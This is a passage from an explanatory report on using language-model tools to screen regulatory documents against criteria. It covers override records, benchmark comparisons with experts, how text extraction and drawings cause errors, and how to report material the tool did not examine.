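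For the fourth item, the tool has found the plan's objective and its number of wells but can't determine whether that number is enough to meet the objective. This is serious, and the reason is clear, so the item goes to a statistician. The department wants to estimate the share of wells above the nitrate limit to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. With 40 randomly chosen wells, the margin of error could be as large as 15 points. Guaranteeing a margin of 10 points in a large county would take about 96 wells. The statistician suggests either more wells or a less ambitious objective, and leaves the choice to the department.

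The last flag is for the plan's missing list of abbreviations. It is correct, but the EPA marks this row as best practice. The reviewer notes the flag in the file and mentions the list in her letter as optional.

She then checks ten serious criteria that the tool marked as met. Nine are fine. The tenth requires the plan to describe how the laboratory keeps its accreditation current for the substances and materials in question. The tool had quoted a genuine sentence about annual accreditation, but that sentence covers only metals, not nitrate. She changes the verdict from met to partly met, which is also an override, and adds the item to the letter.

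An override needs a record that someone else can understand later. The reviewer's entry for the holding time looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Maximum holding times for samples |
| Tool's finding | Missing, serious, sure |
| Reviewer's finding | Met |
| Evidence | Section B2 refers to Appendix C, which gives 48 hours for nitrate |
| Cause of the error | The tool received the main file without its appendices |
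| Decided by | Name of the reviewer, with the date |
| Follow-up | Add the appendices and repeat the affected checks |

SARIF has a comparable record for results that a user wants to set aside. In the copy of its definition on Hugging Face, the record has a field for a justification and a status of accepted, under review or rejected. The status would also be useful in a permit office, because a second person could approve overrides on serious criteria before they take effect.

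The department sends a revised plan with 100 wells, a new quality assurance manager, the shorter period of validity and evidence of accreditation for nitrate. The office runs the tool again on every criterion, since a correction in one place can cause a defect in another. The false flag disappears now that the appendices are included. The tool raises one new flag because the page headers still carry the old version number, and the department corrects them the same day. The reviewer closes the original five flags, marking three as corrected, one as overridden and one as noted, and records the accreditation defect as a miss.

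Four of the tool's five flags on this plan were correct, a precision of 80 percent, which is good by the usual measure. However, one of those four concerned an optional list, and the tool missed a problem that could have left the department with 100 nitrate results from a laboratory without the right accreditation. The override record is also useful beyond this plan. If the same false flag on holding times appears in the next ten plans, the office can look for one cause in how it uploads files. It can also use the count of misses to decide whether a person should always check accreditation.

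## Tests of the tools against expert judgement

An office can calculate a tool's sensitivity and specificity only if it already knows the right answer for each criterion. Some researchers plant errors in documents and count how many the tool finds, while others compare the tool's verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same documents. If no reference answers exist, an expert can still rate the tool's reviews. The ratings show whether the reviews are useful, but not how many defects they missed.

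### Six tests and their reference answers

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese national standards, which must follow detailed drafting rules. A program introduced the structural and formatting errors, and a language model wrote the errors that depend on meaning. A tool got credit only if it named the correct section, error group and error type within that group.

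In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on a much smaller scale at Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company. They took pairs of software design documents and changed details in one of each pair, such as renaming a process from "execute" to "execution".

Three other studies relied on expert judgement. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested whether language models could judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act. Real compliance documentation is rarely public, so they had a language model write excerpts of documentation for fictional systems with purposes such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Legal experts then scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in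 *Simplifying software compliance*, tested a tool called DoXpert on the same law, using draft documentation for real open-source systems.

The third of these studies is Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues' *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* (2026). Their tool, LEXI, differs slightly from the others in that it rates the risk of applications for generic medicines, so that assessors know where to concentrate their review. A flag from LEXI means a high-risk rating. The study is included because it tested the tool on real submissions to two regulators, in South Africa and Botswana.

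In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) worked on assurance cases without reference answers. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for its intended use.

| Study | Documents | Criteria | Reference answers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 488 national standards with 7,306 planted errors | 25 types of drafting error in five groups | The planted errors | 14, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol |
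| Fukuda and colleagues | Five pairs of design documents per test, two planted errors in each pair | Consistency between the two documents | The planted errors | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Marino and colleagues | 120 synthetic excerpts | Five articles of the AI Act, one per excerpt | Median score of three legal experts | Ten, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Sovrano and colleagues | Draft documentation for two AI systems | The AI Act's documentation requirements | Three legal experts | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, alone and within DoXpert |
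| Danks and colleagues | 60 medicines dossiers | 15 risk criteria | Ratings agreed by the regulators' assessors | Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters |
| Yu and colleagues | Four assurance cases | Four review criteria from a published standard | None; a co-author rated the reviews | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash |

### Presence of an item

Tools have been fairly good at checking documents against published criteria for some time. In *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah gave GPT-4 closed questions from a conference checklist together with the relevant sections of research papers, and it answered 87 percent of the 119 questions correctly. They also planted one error in each of 13 short papers, and GPT-4 found seven. That result is now only of historical interest, but models still have difficulty with planted errors. In the test on national standards, GPT-5.5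 found 51 percent of them. This task was far harder, so the similar percentages don't mean that models stopped improving. An average standard had 15 planted errors spread over more than 130 sections, and the model also had to classify each error.

The results varied widely by type of error:

| Group of errors | Example | Found by GPT-5.5 | Best of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The text covers products outside the stated scope | 82% | 82% |
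| Structure | An appendix has no label saying whether it is binding | 72% | 76% |
| References | A standard cited in the text is not in the reference list | 44% | 60% |
| Strength of wording | "Should" replaces "shall" in a mandatory requirement | 42% | 42% |
| Terms | One concept has different names in different sections | 19% | 26% |

GPT-5.6-sol's overall result was slightly higher, at 52 percent, but its published document-level percentages are all multiples of 1/46. This suggests that Wang and colleagues ran it on 46 standards rather than 488, so the GPT-5.5 figures are safer to rely on.

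LEXI did very well on criteria that it could settle by finding a record. For example, one criterion depends on whether a trusted body has already assessed the active ingredient, which LEXI can check by looking up certificates in official databases. In 60 dossiers, it made no errors on this criterion or on the equivalent criteria for the finished product and for the study comparing that product with the original medicine.

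The assurance case reviews show a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), DeepSeek-R1's reviews with step-by-step instructions scored 1.55 for usefulness on syntax, which includes duplicate labels and claims without evidence, and 3.15 on whether the argument was complete and clear to a reader. But even on syntax, the models could be relied on to find only about half of the duplicate labels, and they sometimes overlooked claims that the author had marked as undeveloped.

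One safety case, for a pain-relief pump, used the label G3 for two different claims. Only the second had evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither did. This false flag came from the duplicate label, which a short program could have found before the model saw the document.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether explicit rules improve reviews. They used templates that required the model to give the label of each faulty element, describe the problem and suggest a correction. This made GPT-4.1's reviews much more specific, improving its average informativeness score from about 3.2 to 1.5 (lower is better). Its coherence score, which measures freedom from invented or nonsensical statements, stayed at about 2.2. A well-organised report is easier to check, but its format does not show that its findings are correct.

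### Consistency between sections and documents

The low score for terms in the national standards test is striking because ordinary software could find some of these errors, such as a defined term that never appears in the text or a gap in the numbering of definitions. Other errors, such as a term used in a sense that differs from its definition, require the model to compare passages that may be many pages apart.

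GPT-5.5 found 82 percent of the errors in which a standard went beyond its scope, even though finding them also requires comparing sections. One likely reason is that the scope is a short section in a predictable place, so the text to compare the rest of the document with is easy to find, whereas a second name for a technical concept could appear anywhere.

At Fujitsu, the format of the input mattered as much as the model. Many of the company's design documents are spreadsheets with complicated tables. When Fukuda and colleagues supplied them as plain comma-separated text, GPT-4o found 53 percent of the planted inconsistencies. It found 96 percent when it first converted the same documents to Markdown, which separates headings from values more clearly. JSON, another structured format, worked better for documents made up mainly of codes and symbols.

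These results were for documents of under 500 Japanese characters. GPT-4o still found 89 percent of inconsistencies in documents of 4,000 to 5,000 characters, but only 47 percent at 5,000 to 6,000 and 33 percent at 6,000 to 7,000. The model missed some inconsistencies because the conversion had lost information, and others despite having all the information. In Fujitsu's trials with the car industry, nearly 70 percent of design documents were longer than 5,000 characters.

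GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can handle far longer inputs, so the 5,000-character limit is unlikely to apply to them. An office can still use the same test method, planting the same few errors in short, medium and long documents to find the length at which its own tool begins to fail.

Several passes over a document can find more errors than a single pass. Wang and colleagues built GB/T-Reviewer, a system in which one pass checks the whole standard, others concentrate on particular groups or types of error, and fixed rules search for problems such as missing references. The system then merges the findings and removes duplicates. With GPT-5.5, this raised the share of errors found from 51 to 73 percent. Without the pass over the whole document, the share fell to about 42 percent, lower than with a single prompt. At least in this design, specialised checks therefore need to supplement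 a reading of the whole document.

The improvement probably came with a very large number of false flags. Wang and colleagues do not report precision, but it is possible to make a rough estimate from their overall score. For each document, the score is

recall × e^(−share of errors missed) × (1 − 0.15 × F / (F + 100))

where recall is the share of planted errors found and F is the number of findings that match no planted error. The last part is a very mild penalty. A hundred unmatched findings in one document reduce the score by 7.5 percent, and no number of them can reduce it by more than 15 percent.

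With a recall of 73 percent, GB/T-Reviewer's score would be at least 0.56 before the penalty. The published score is 0.51, about 9 percent lower, which implies an average of at least 145 unmatched findings per standard. About 11 findings per standard matched a planted error, which on this estimate is at most 7 percent of the total. Some of the rest may be real faults already in the document. Even so, an office that adopted such a system for its higher sensitivity would need a plan for handling more than 150 findings per document.

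### Adequacy of content

The best models agreed closely with experts when judging compliance with the AI Act. Marino and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.863 and was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 scored 0.849, and the weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.624.

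The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. o3 mini scored 54 percent of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 percent lower. If an office flagged every excerpt with a low score, nearly all of this model's errors would raise the risk of missing a weak excerpt. GPT-4o also scored too high, by almost half a point on average, but it ranked the excerpts about as well as GPT-5. The obvious remedy is to raise the cutoff for flagging. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced the overscoring but made its other results worse.

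The two tests set different tasks, so their results do not show that models judge adequacy better than they check consistency. In the test on the AI Act, each prompt contained a short excerpt, a description of the system and the one article that applied, so the model did not have to find the relevant passage or decide which rule to use. In the test on national standards, the model had to search a whole document for 25 types of error. A fair comparison would test both kinds of criterion on the same documents.

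The main results also cover only the scores. The experts and the models both wrote reasons, but Marino and colleagues leave comparing those reasons to later work. A model could therefore match the experts in failing an excerpt but cite the wrong defect, as MIT Solve's tool often did with failed applications.

DoXpert's results were more modest. Sovrano and colleagues found a moderate, statistically significant correlation between its assessments and those of the legal experts. ChatGPT on its own did poorly, especially on longer documents. When a document was too long for a single prompt, the software split it into pieces, had ChatGPT score each piece from 1 to 5 on every question, and kept the highest score, so a single generous score could hide a gap. DoXpert instead retrieves the paragraphs most relevant to each question and uses ChatGPT only to paraphrase them.

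LEXI was less accurate on technical properties than on existing certificates. It was right 87 percent of the time on how well an ingredient dissolves and passes into the body, and 90 percent on the complexity of the manufacturing process. In an earlier round of tests, it also miscalculated the amount of active ingredient and so gave the wrong rating for the therapeutic index, the margin between an effective dose and a harmful one.

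In the standards test, the strength of wording is a small example of adequacy. "The valve shall close", "the valve should close" and "the valve may close" are all grammatical, so a reviewer can find the error only by knowing whether closing the valve is meant to be compulsory. The best model found 42 percent of such errors. Fujitsu's tests did not include questions of this kind. Fukuda and colleagues list 11 perspectives from which engineers review a design, but they excluded those that need an experienced engineer, such as whether the design is feasible, because they judged these to be beyond general-purpose models at the time.

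In the assurance case reviews, the models often flagged valid evidence simply because it was in accompanying documents that they had not received.

### When experts disagree

In all these comparisons, the experts' answer counts as correct, but the experts often disagree with each other. Marino and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They got 0.651, which they consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one consistently strict annotator and one consistently generous one. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept them because excluding people after seeing the results could bias the test.

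For one excerpt about credit scoring, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 on risk management. The median is 5, so a model that gave a 1 would count as four points wrong, even though it agreed with one of the experts. On such an excerpt, the test can't determine whether the model made a mistake. The disagreement is still useful, because it identifies a criterion that an office should clarify before expecting any tool to apply it.

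Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.863 measures its agreement with a median of three scores, which smooths out individual quirks, whereas the experts' 0.651 measures agreement between individuals. The model's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it is more reliable than the lawyers. A fair test would compare each expert with the median of the other experts, and the model with the same medians.

While LEXI's developers were building the tool, assessors interpreted some criteria differently, particularly the two on product specifications, and skipped questions they considered irrelevant. The final validation did not include those two criteria. For the South African dossiers in that validation, two assessors worked independently, at first without seeing LEXI's ratings, and then settled their differences together. This is a sensible way to obtain a reference answer, but agreement with it is easier to achieve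 when the most disputed criteria are left out.

Experts can also miss defects that they would agree about if shown them. When Wang and colleagues asked two groups to classify a sample of the planted errors, the groups agreed on the type 96 percent of the time. Other reviewers, who searched the standards without knowing what errors they contained, found and correctly classified 83 percent. This was well above any model's result, though the reviewers worked on a different sample of documents.

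When a test uses ordinary human reviews as its reference, a defect that only the tool finds counts as a false flag, and the tool is marked correct when it misses a defect that the reviewers also missed. Agreement with experts can show that a tool reaches much the same conclusions as current reviewers. To find defects that both would miss, testers have to plant them or follow the documents long enough for problems to appear.

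### Planted errors and tidy documents

A tester who plants errors knows exactly what there is to find, but also chooses which errors to plant and how many. Each of the national standards had between 10 and 18 planted errors, and nobody knows whether real drafts have a similar number or mix. If a committee mostly gets its structure right but struggles with terms, a tool's sensitivity on its drafts would be closer to 19 percent than to 72 percent.

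Planted errors also tend to contradict the rest of the document. If someone changes a process name in one file, the original name still appears everywhere else. An author who misunderstands a requirement, however, may repeat the mistake throughout, leaving no inconsistency to reveal it. Marino and colleagues had a related problem when they first generated their excerpts. Short prompts produced violations that were far too obvious, and making them plausible took several rounds of revision with legal experts.

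Real documents also contain natural errors, which can distort the count. The estimate that gave 145 unmatched findings for GB/T-Reviewer gives at least 55 per standard for the human reviewers. Trained people probably did not invent that many faults. They may have noticed real defects in the original text, or the published figures may be inconsistent. A tester can reduce this uncertainty by having someone check a sample of the unmatched findings.

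Fujitsu's precision was as high as 99 percent, but every pair of documents contained two errors, so the test could not show how often the model would report a problem in a pair that had none. Each test also had only ten distinct errors. The model looked for each of them ten times, which measured how stable its answers were but did not make the sample of errors more varied.

Synthetic documents may not resemble real ones. The legal experts in the AI Act test gave the excerpts a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5, but each excerpt dealt with only one article, and one model had written them all. Professionals told Marino and colleagues that a real assessment often involves a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. The experts could also consult outside sources during the test, while the models had only the material in the prompt.

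When LEXI moved from South Africa to Botswana, its developer had to change it so that it could find the right sections of each dossier. South Africa requires applicants to use a standard electronic format with fixed names for files and folders. Botswana had not yet introduced this format, and one file name appeared in 11 non-standard variations across 30 dossiers. After the change, LEXI classified 28 of the 30 Botswana dossiers correctly, compared with 27 of 30 in South Africa. Its accuracy was lower on some individual criteria, falling to 80 percent for the solubility and permeability of the ingredient. An office that buys a tool tested elsewhere should expect a similar period of adjustment, and should set aside some of its own files to test the tool afterwards.

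### What a single accuracy figure can hide

LEXI classified 55 of the 60 dossiers correctly (92 percent), including 31 of the 32 high-risk dossiers and 24 of the 28 low-risk ones. These are good results, but the sample is small. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 84 to almost 100 percent, so the true rate of missed high-risk dossiers could be anywhere from almost none to about one in six. Three authors work for the developer, though the company had no part in setting the reference answers.

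More than half of these dossiers were high-risk, so a tool that never flagged anything would have scored only 47 percent. If only 5 percent of criteria were unmet, the same tool would score 95 percent.

LEXI misclassified only five dossiers, but it made 28 errors in its 900 ratings of individual criteria. In at least ten of these, it gave a low rating to something that the assessors considered high-risk. Such errors may not matter for deciding which dossiers need a full review, but they would matter if assessors used the same ratings to decide which parts of a dossier to skip.

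The rating for the therapeutic index shows why counts are necessary for each criterion. LEXI's accuracy here was 97 percent, with two errors, both misses. The accuracy would be the same if only two of the 60 medicines had a dangerously narrow margin and LEXI missed both, or if 30 had one and it found 28. For each criterion that it considers serious, an office comparing tools should therefore ask how many times the criterion was unmet in the test and how many of those cases the tool missed.

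## What a text-only review cannot see

An accuracy figure covers only the material that the tool received. A text-only review uses text extracted from a file by software, which leaves out the drawings and often damages the tables. A multimodal model can process page images as well as text, but it still misreads many drawings. Other criteria depend on facts outside the file, such as what a laboratory did on a particular day, and no tool can establish those by reading the file.

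### What extraction loses

No publicly available parser (the software that extracts text from a PDF) is consistently error-free, according to *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025), and mathematics is especially difficult. *DOCR-Inspector* (2025) includes formulas extracted as ordinary text among its error types. If 10⁻³ loses its superscript formatting, for example, the screening tool receives "10-3", which could be a range, a subtraction or a reference number. Equations and tables also caused errors in the AI reviews at AAAI-26, an artificial intelligence conference.

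Text extraction keeps at most the printed words and numbers from a drawing. It may return "corridor" and "1,200" without the lines that show which distance the number refers to. It returns nothing from a scanned drawing unless the software also runs character recognition.

An ink signature on a scanned page is an image, so the signed and unsigned versions of an approval page can produce the same text: a name, a job title and the word "Date". A linked spreadsheet or laboratory certificate leaves only its file name in the text. If the tool has a length limit, as the NeurIPS Checklist Assistant did, it does not process the pages after the cutoff, which are often the appendices.

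Some of the most harmful errors are very small. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of document conversion, treats a lost "not" and a changed digit as critical errors, yet a changed digit hardly affects the usual word-matching scores. A converter could score very well and still turn a limit of 0.5 into 0.8. In one example from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), the converter dropped the label "Social" and its weight of 25 percent from a table of environmental, social and governance ratings but kept all three scores, which left one score without a label. *TexOCR* (2026) reports that converters also often omit part of a paragraph at the top or bottom of a page.

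*Industrial-Instruction* (2026) gives some idea of how common such problems are. Its software had trouble with 291 of 7,525 pages from industrial reports, or about 4 percent. The 906 documents averaged eight pages, so if the problem pages were spread at random, more than a quarter of the documents had at least one.

### A false flag from a correct table

Damage to a table can make a complete document look defective. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal exam questions extracted from PDF tables. Forty failed a basic check for four answer options and one correct answer, although all were complete in the original. The parser had not recognised a word with extra space between its letters and had dropped the option beside it. In another 942 cases, the cell with the question number was not extracted, and a simple parser would have merged two questions into one.

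The same kind of fault could affect a project plan. In this invented example, the plan must show that the laboratory can detect each substance at the level of concern. The parser fails to read the detection limit for lead and moves the other entries in that column up one row. All values are in micrograms per litre.

| Substance | Level of concern | Detection limit in the plan | Detection limit after extraction |
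|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Arsenic | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| Copper | 1,300 | 50 | (blank) |

The plan meets the criterion for all three substances, but the extracted text gives a detection limit for arsenic that is five times the level of concern and omits the limit for copper. The tool therefore flags both. It has compared the numbers correctly, and a program that checks its quotation against the same faulty text won't catch the error. A human reviewer has to open the original PDF to see the mistake.

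A caption can cause the opposite error. Suppose a plan must include a map of the sampling locations, and it contains the caption "Figure 3: Map of the 40 sampling wells". A text-only tool finds the caption and marks the criterion as met. But the map itself may be missing because of a broken link, or it may show last year's wells.

Researchers testing whether models can read figures have to rule out answers that come from the text alone. In *MMArch*, Du, An and colleagues (2026) used figures from papers on architecture and civil engineering. They first had a model attempt each question without the figure, and discarded any it answered correctly from the wording or caption. An office can run a similar test on its own tool by deleting the figures from a few good documents, leaving the captions, and counting how many of the criteria that depend on the figures the tool still marks as met.

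### What a multimodal model still misreads

DesignQA, a 2024 benchmark of 1,451 questions, was an early test of whether models could find and apply rules in engineering documents. Tests from 2026 focus more on the drawings, and their results depend heavily on whether the answer is printed in words.

*AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models count four kinds of item on 120 floor plans. The table shows how often three of the models got the exact number.

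| Item | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Toilets | 82% | 76% | 76% |
| Doors | 39% | 28% | 16% |
| Windows | 34% | 27% | 16% |

The gap is probably because bedrooms and toilets often have labels, while doors and windows are mostly arcs and breaks in a wall. Under the prompt's rules, each leaf of a double door counted separately and sliding doors counted as windows, so some errors may also have come from misapplying these rules rather than misreading the drawing.

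In a second test, with 192 questions about 21 drawings, the strongest models correctly answered up to 95 percent of the questions about printed text. Scores on spatial relations, such as which rooms adjoin, usually ranged from 60 to just under 80 percent. Kondratenko and colleagues advise against relying on such models alone to check fire escape routes or travel distances.

Newer models have not solved the counting problem. Li, Yang and Xu (2026) put 1,574 questions to models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*. Gemini had the best overall score, 59 percent, but on one collection of floor plans it scored only 17 percent, against 25 percent for Claude and 26 percent for GPT. All three scored between 86 and 91 percent on diagrams of molecules, which raised their overall results. The floor-plan scores are all whole percentages,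 which suggests a sample of about 100 questions, so the differences between the three models could easily be chance. The test also limited the share of drawings with only a few items to count, which made it harder than a random selection would have been.

A correct total can hide errors that cancel out, for instance if a model misses one door and counts a cupboard as a door. Li and colleagues therefore also asked models for the position of each item on some of the drawings. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but the areas it marked scored an average of only 43 out of 100 for how well they matched the correct ones. Missing or badly formatted positions counted as zero, so the score partly measures whether the model followed instructions. For a criterion on the number of exits, an office would still benefit from a tool that marks each exit on the plan, because a human reviewer can check the marks much faster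 than an unexplained total.

A technical reviewer must do more than read the figures. On the 1,212 questions in MMArch, GPT-5.5 scored 52 percent and a panel of architects and engineers scored 95 percent. The largest group of errors, more than a third, arose when a model had to combine what it saw with an engineering principle. Du and colleagues had removed questions that a model answered correctly in at least five of eight attempts, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

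### Scale and agreement between sheets

A tool that checks dimensions on a floor plan has to identify the scale as well as the rooms and doors. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) lists this as a subtask for a vision model but tests the model on only two plans, too few to estimate an error rate.

A drawing's printed scale is wrong once the sheet has been resized. At 1:100, a corridor 1.2 metres wide takes up 12 millimetres on paper. If someone saves the A1 sheet as A3, the corridor shrinks to 6 millimetres, but the label still reads "1:100". A tool that relies on the label will calculate a width of 0.6 metres and wrongly flag the corridor. Written dimensions avoid this problem, and so does a scale bar, because it shrinks with the drawing.

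Construction drawings also contain callouts, short notes with a line to the part they describe. For *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), experts altered callouts and other text in real drawings from public projects. The average score was 100 percent in the two cases where a model could find the wrong callout from the words alone, and 5 percent in the ten where it had to follow the line to the drawing. The difference is very large, although it comes from only twelve cases.

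These averages cover GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus scored zero on every callout without extra tools made by Nomic, where most of the researchers work, so the averages seem to come from runs with those tools. Lack of access to the images doesn't explain the poor results. GPT agents converted pages to images in 96 percent of runs and Claude agents in 32 percent, but converting pages more often did not lead to better results on visual tasks.

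Checking whether sheets agree is easier when both sides of the comparison are text. GPT-5.4 scored 98 out of 100 for comparing a drawing set's list of sheets with the title on each sheet, but 55 for finding conflicts between drawings and written specifications. With Nomic's tools, it scored 72 on the second task.

No model scored above 23 on submittals, which describe the products a contractor intends to use. The reviewer must compare them with both the specifications and the drawings. The agents reported many problems that did not exist. The reference answers for this task also depend partly on professional judgement.

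Mankodiya and colleagues planted errors by editing text and left the surrounding drawn lines unchanged. Their results therefore don't show whether a model would detect a wall drawn in the wrong place with a correct label.

### Checking a building model

Some projects have a building information model, a digital model that records each door as an object with a width, height and position. A program can read the width directly instead of recognising the door's arc on a drawing and measuring it. Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, used language models to turn 12 building rules into short programs, which they ran in the design software Revit on models of a house and an office building.

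A program with exact data can still apply a rule to the wrong object. The exit rule set a minimum width of 36 inches for the required exit, but the published program applied it to every door in the house and flagged nine as too narrow. Two of the nine were less than 16 inches wide and surely not exits, so at least some of the flags are probably false.

The program for ventilation has a defect that could cause misses. The rule requires 5 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute for each person, plus 0.06 for each square foot of floor. As Madireddy and colleagues describe it, the program checks only the floor area. An office of 200 square feet with two occupants needs

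5 × 2 + 0.06 × 200 = 22 cubic feet per minute

but the program would accept 12.

An expert can find both mistakes by reading the programs, but missing data is harder to notice. The check on room sizes relies on the designer's room tags, so it may miss a bedroom without a tag, and the report will show no violation. Madireddy and colleagues acknowledge that models from real projects often contain incomplete or outdated information. If the office approves the drawings rather than the model, someone also has to confirm that both show the same building.

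The comparison of language models reports a "success rate", which is the number of working programs divided by the number of attempts. Grok had the highest average, 77 percent. This rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the checks, because a program that runs without an error message can still return the wrong verdict.

A language model can also introduce errors when it writes up exact data. In one sample report on door widths, the model accepted doors of 0.90 metres, although 36 inches is 0.914 metres. It also gave the narrow doors' width first as 0.70 metres and then as 0.78. The prompt asked about "building standards" without stating the limit.

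### Extract

Extract is a tool for digitising English planning records. MHCLG, the ministry responsible for housing and local government, developed it with i.AI, the government's applied AI team. It has to combine text and images much as a screening tool for plans would, although it doesn't compare documents with criteria. i.AI has published an unusually detailed account of where Extract fails.

Extract handles three types of record: conservation areas, tree preservation orders and Article 4 directions, which withdraw automatic permission for certain kinds of development. MHCLG's *Extract* (2025) describes how a language model pulls names, dates and decisions from the text, while other models trace the boundary on the scanned map. The tool then uses features that appear on both the old map and a modern one, such as road junctions, to stretch and rotate the boundary into position.

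In *Extract evaluation*, i.AI compared Extract's output with existing records for 413 documents. On tree preservation orders, the tool was better at reading text than at reading maps. It would list every protected tree and area in an estimated 90 to 97 percent of orders, but would place at least 80 percent of them close to the right spot in only 58 to 72 percent of orders. It failed to locate one map that had no road names, addresses or council name.

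For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, a result counted as good if it overlapped the manually drawn area by at least 80 percent. The estimated success rate was 81 to 89 percent for conservation areas but only 40 to 58 percent for Article 4 directions, which are often older and have fewer landmarks on their maps.

Even a result that passes this test can need correction. Suppose a protected strip of land is 100 metres wide and the tool places it 10 metres too far to one side. The correct strip and the tool's strip share 90 metres of a combined width of 110, an overlap of 82 percent. That overlap counts as good, but a 10-metre error could put a neighbour's house under the wrong rules.

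The output also varies. When i.AI ran Extract three times on the same documents, 64 percent of the drafts were good every time and 22 percent were poor every time. The remaining 14 percent were sometimes good and sometimes poor. (The text of the evaluation puts this group at about one in five, but its table gives 14 percent.)

According to the evaluation, Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution", and about two-thirds of its drafts are likely to need only minor edits, with the rest needing more work. When the tool became available to every planning authority in England in June 2026, MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) explained that users check and correct all output before exporting it. MHCLG's *Extract* (2026) says officers have to confirm the records because planning decisions may later rely on them. i.AI estimates that the tool roughly halves the time the work takes, including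 this checking, but has little confidence in the figure because only a few people took part in the timing tests.

### What no reading of the file can settle

In a few cases, Extract listed trees or areas that were missing from the existing record because a tree had since been felled or an area removed from the order. It had read the original order correctly, but the old map could not show later changes. The same limit applies to any criterion that concerns the world outside the document, and better models won't remove it.

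A laboratory's report might state that every batch of samples included a blank, a sample of pure water that goes through the same steps to reveal contamination. If the staff skipped the blanks and copied in an earlier result, the report could still be complete and consistent. To find out, someone would have to check the instrument's records, visit the laboratory or talk to the people who did the work.

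A calculation can be free of arithmetical errors and still rest on a false assumption. For a simple beam with an evenly spread load, the greatest bending moment is

w × L² / 8

where w is the load per metre and L is the span. With a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre and a span of 6 metres, the result is 45 kilonewton-metres, well within the capacity of a beam that can bear 60. A tool can confirm all of this. But if the owner plans to fill the room with shelves of paper records and the true load is 20 kilonewtons per metre, the result is 90, and the beam is too weak. If the file describes the room only as an office, no amount of checking the formula will reveal the owner's plans.

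An approved building plan might show an emergency exit that opens onto a clear path, but the neighbour may have put up a wall across the path since the survey, or the builder may have moved the door. A photograph in the file helps only if it shows the right building at the right time, so an inspector has to go and look.

In all three examples, a tool can report only that the document contains the required statement. "Met" is therefore a misleading label when the criterion requires the work or the building itself to be correct. The report could use "stated in the document" instead, which makes it obvious that someone still has to verify the fact.

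### Reporting what the tool did not examine

A tool that could not read something should report it as "not examined", much like W3C's "untested", and never as "met". It should use "cannot be judged" only when it has read the material but can't reach a conclusion. A "not examined" entry should identify the material and why the tool could not read it, so that a human reviewer knows what to open.

*The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) gives instructions to an AI agent that extracts schedules from clinical trial protocols. If a page's text is unusable, the agent must read an image of the page. If the image shows no schedule, the agent must report this plainly and describe what the page does contain. A reader can then tell a missing schedule from one that the software failed to extract.

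The correct entry also depends on what the criterion requires. Suppose a tool has read only the first 60 pages of an 80-page plan, without its images or attachments:

| Criterion | What the tool found | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| The plan contains a sampling schedule | A schedule on page 20 | Met, with the quotation and page |
| The plan contains a sampling schedule | No schedule on pages 1–60 | Not found on pages 1–60; pages 61–80 not examined |
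| Every page shows the version number | The number on pages 1–60 | Pages 61–80 not examined |
| A map shows the sampling locations | A caption on page 12 | Map not examined; caption found |
| The laboratory is accredited for nitrate | A link to a certificate | Certificate not examined |

Unread pages don't matter in the first row, where one passage is enough to show that an item is present, but they do matter when the tool concludes that something is missing or when the criterion covers every page. In the scheme for choosing actions, "not examined" should count as a flag and go to a human reviewer whenever the criterion is serious.

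Software can detect many of these gaps. It can compare the number of pages in the file with the number it processed, list the attachments it did not receive, and mark pages that contain an image but almost no text. It usually can't detect a single changed digit or a column that has moved up by one row, because the extracted text looks normal. Reviewers who sample the unflagged items should therefore work from the original file, not the extracted text.

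## Trials and surveys at research conferences

Three large AI conferences have run checking or reviewing tools on live submissions and published detailed accounts. Computer science conferences review whole papers and are a main route to publication, so authors had something at stake. Most of the evidence concerns what people thought of the feedback and what they did with it, rather than whether it was correct. Only the account of the AAAI-26 conference reports a test on known errors.

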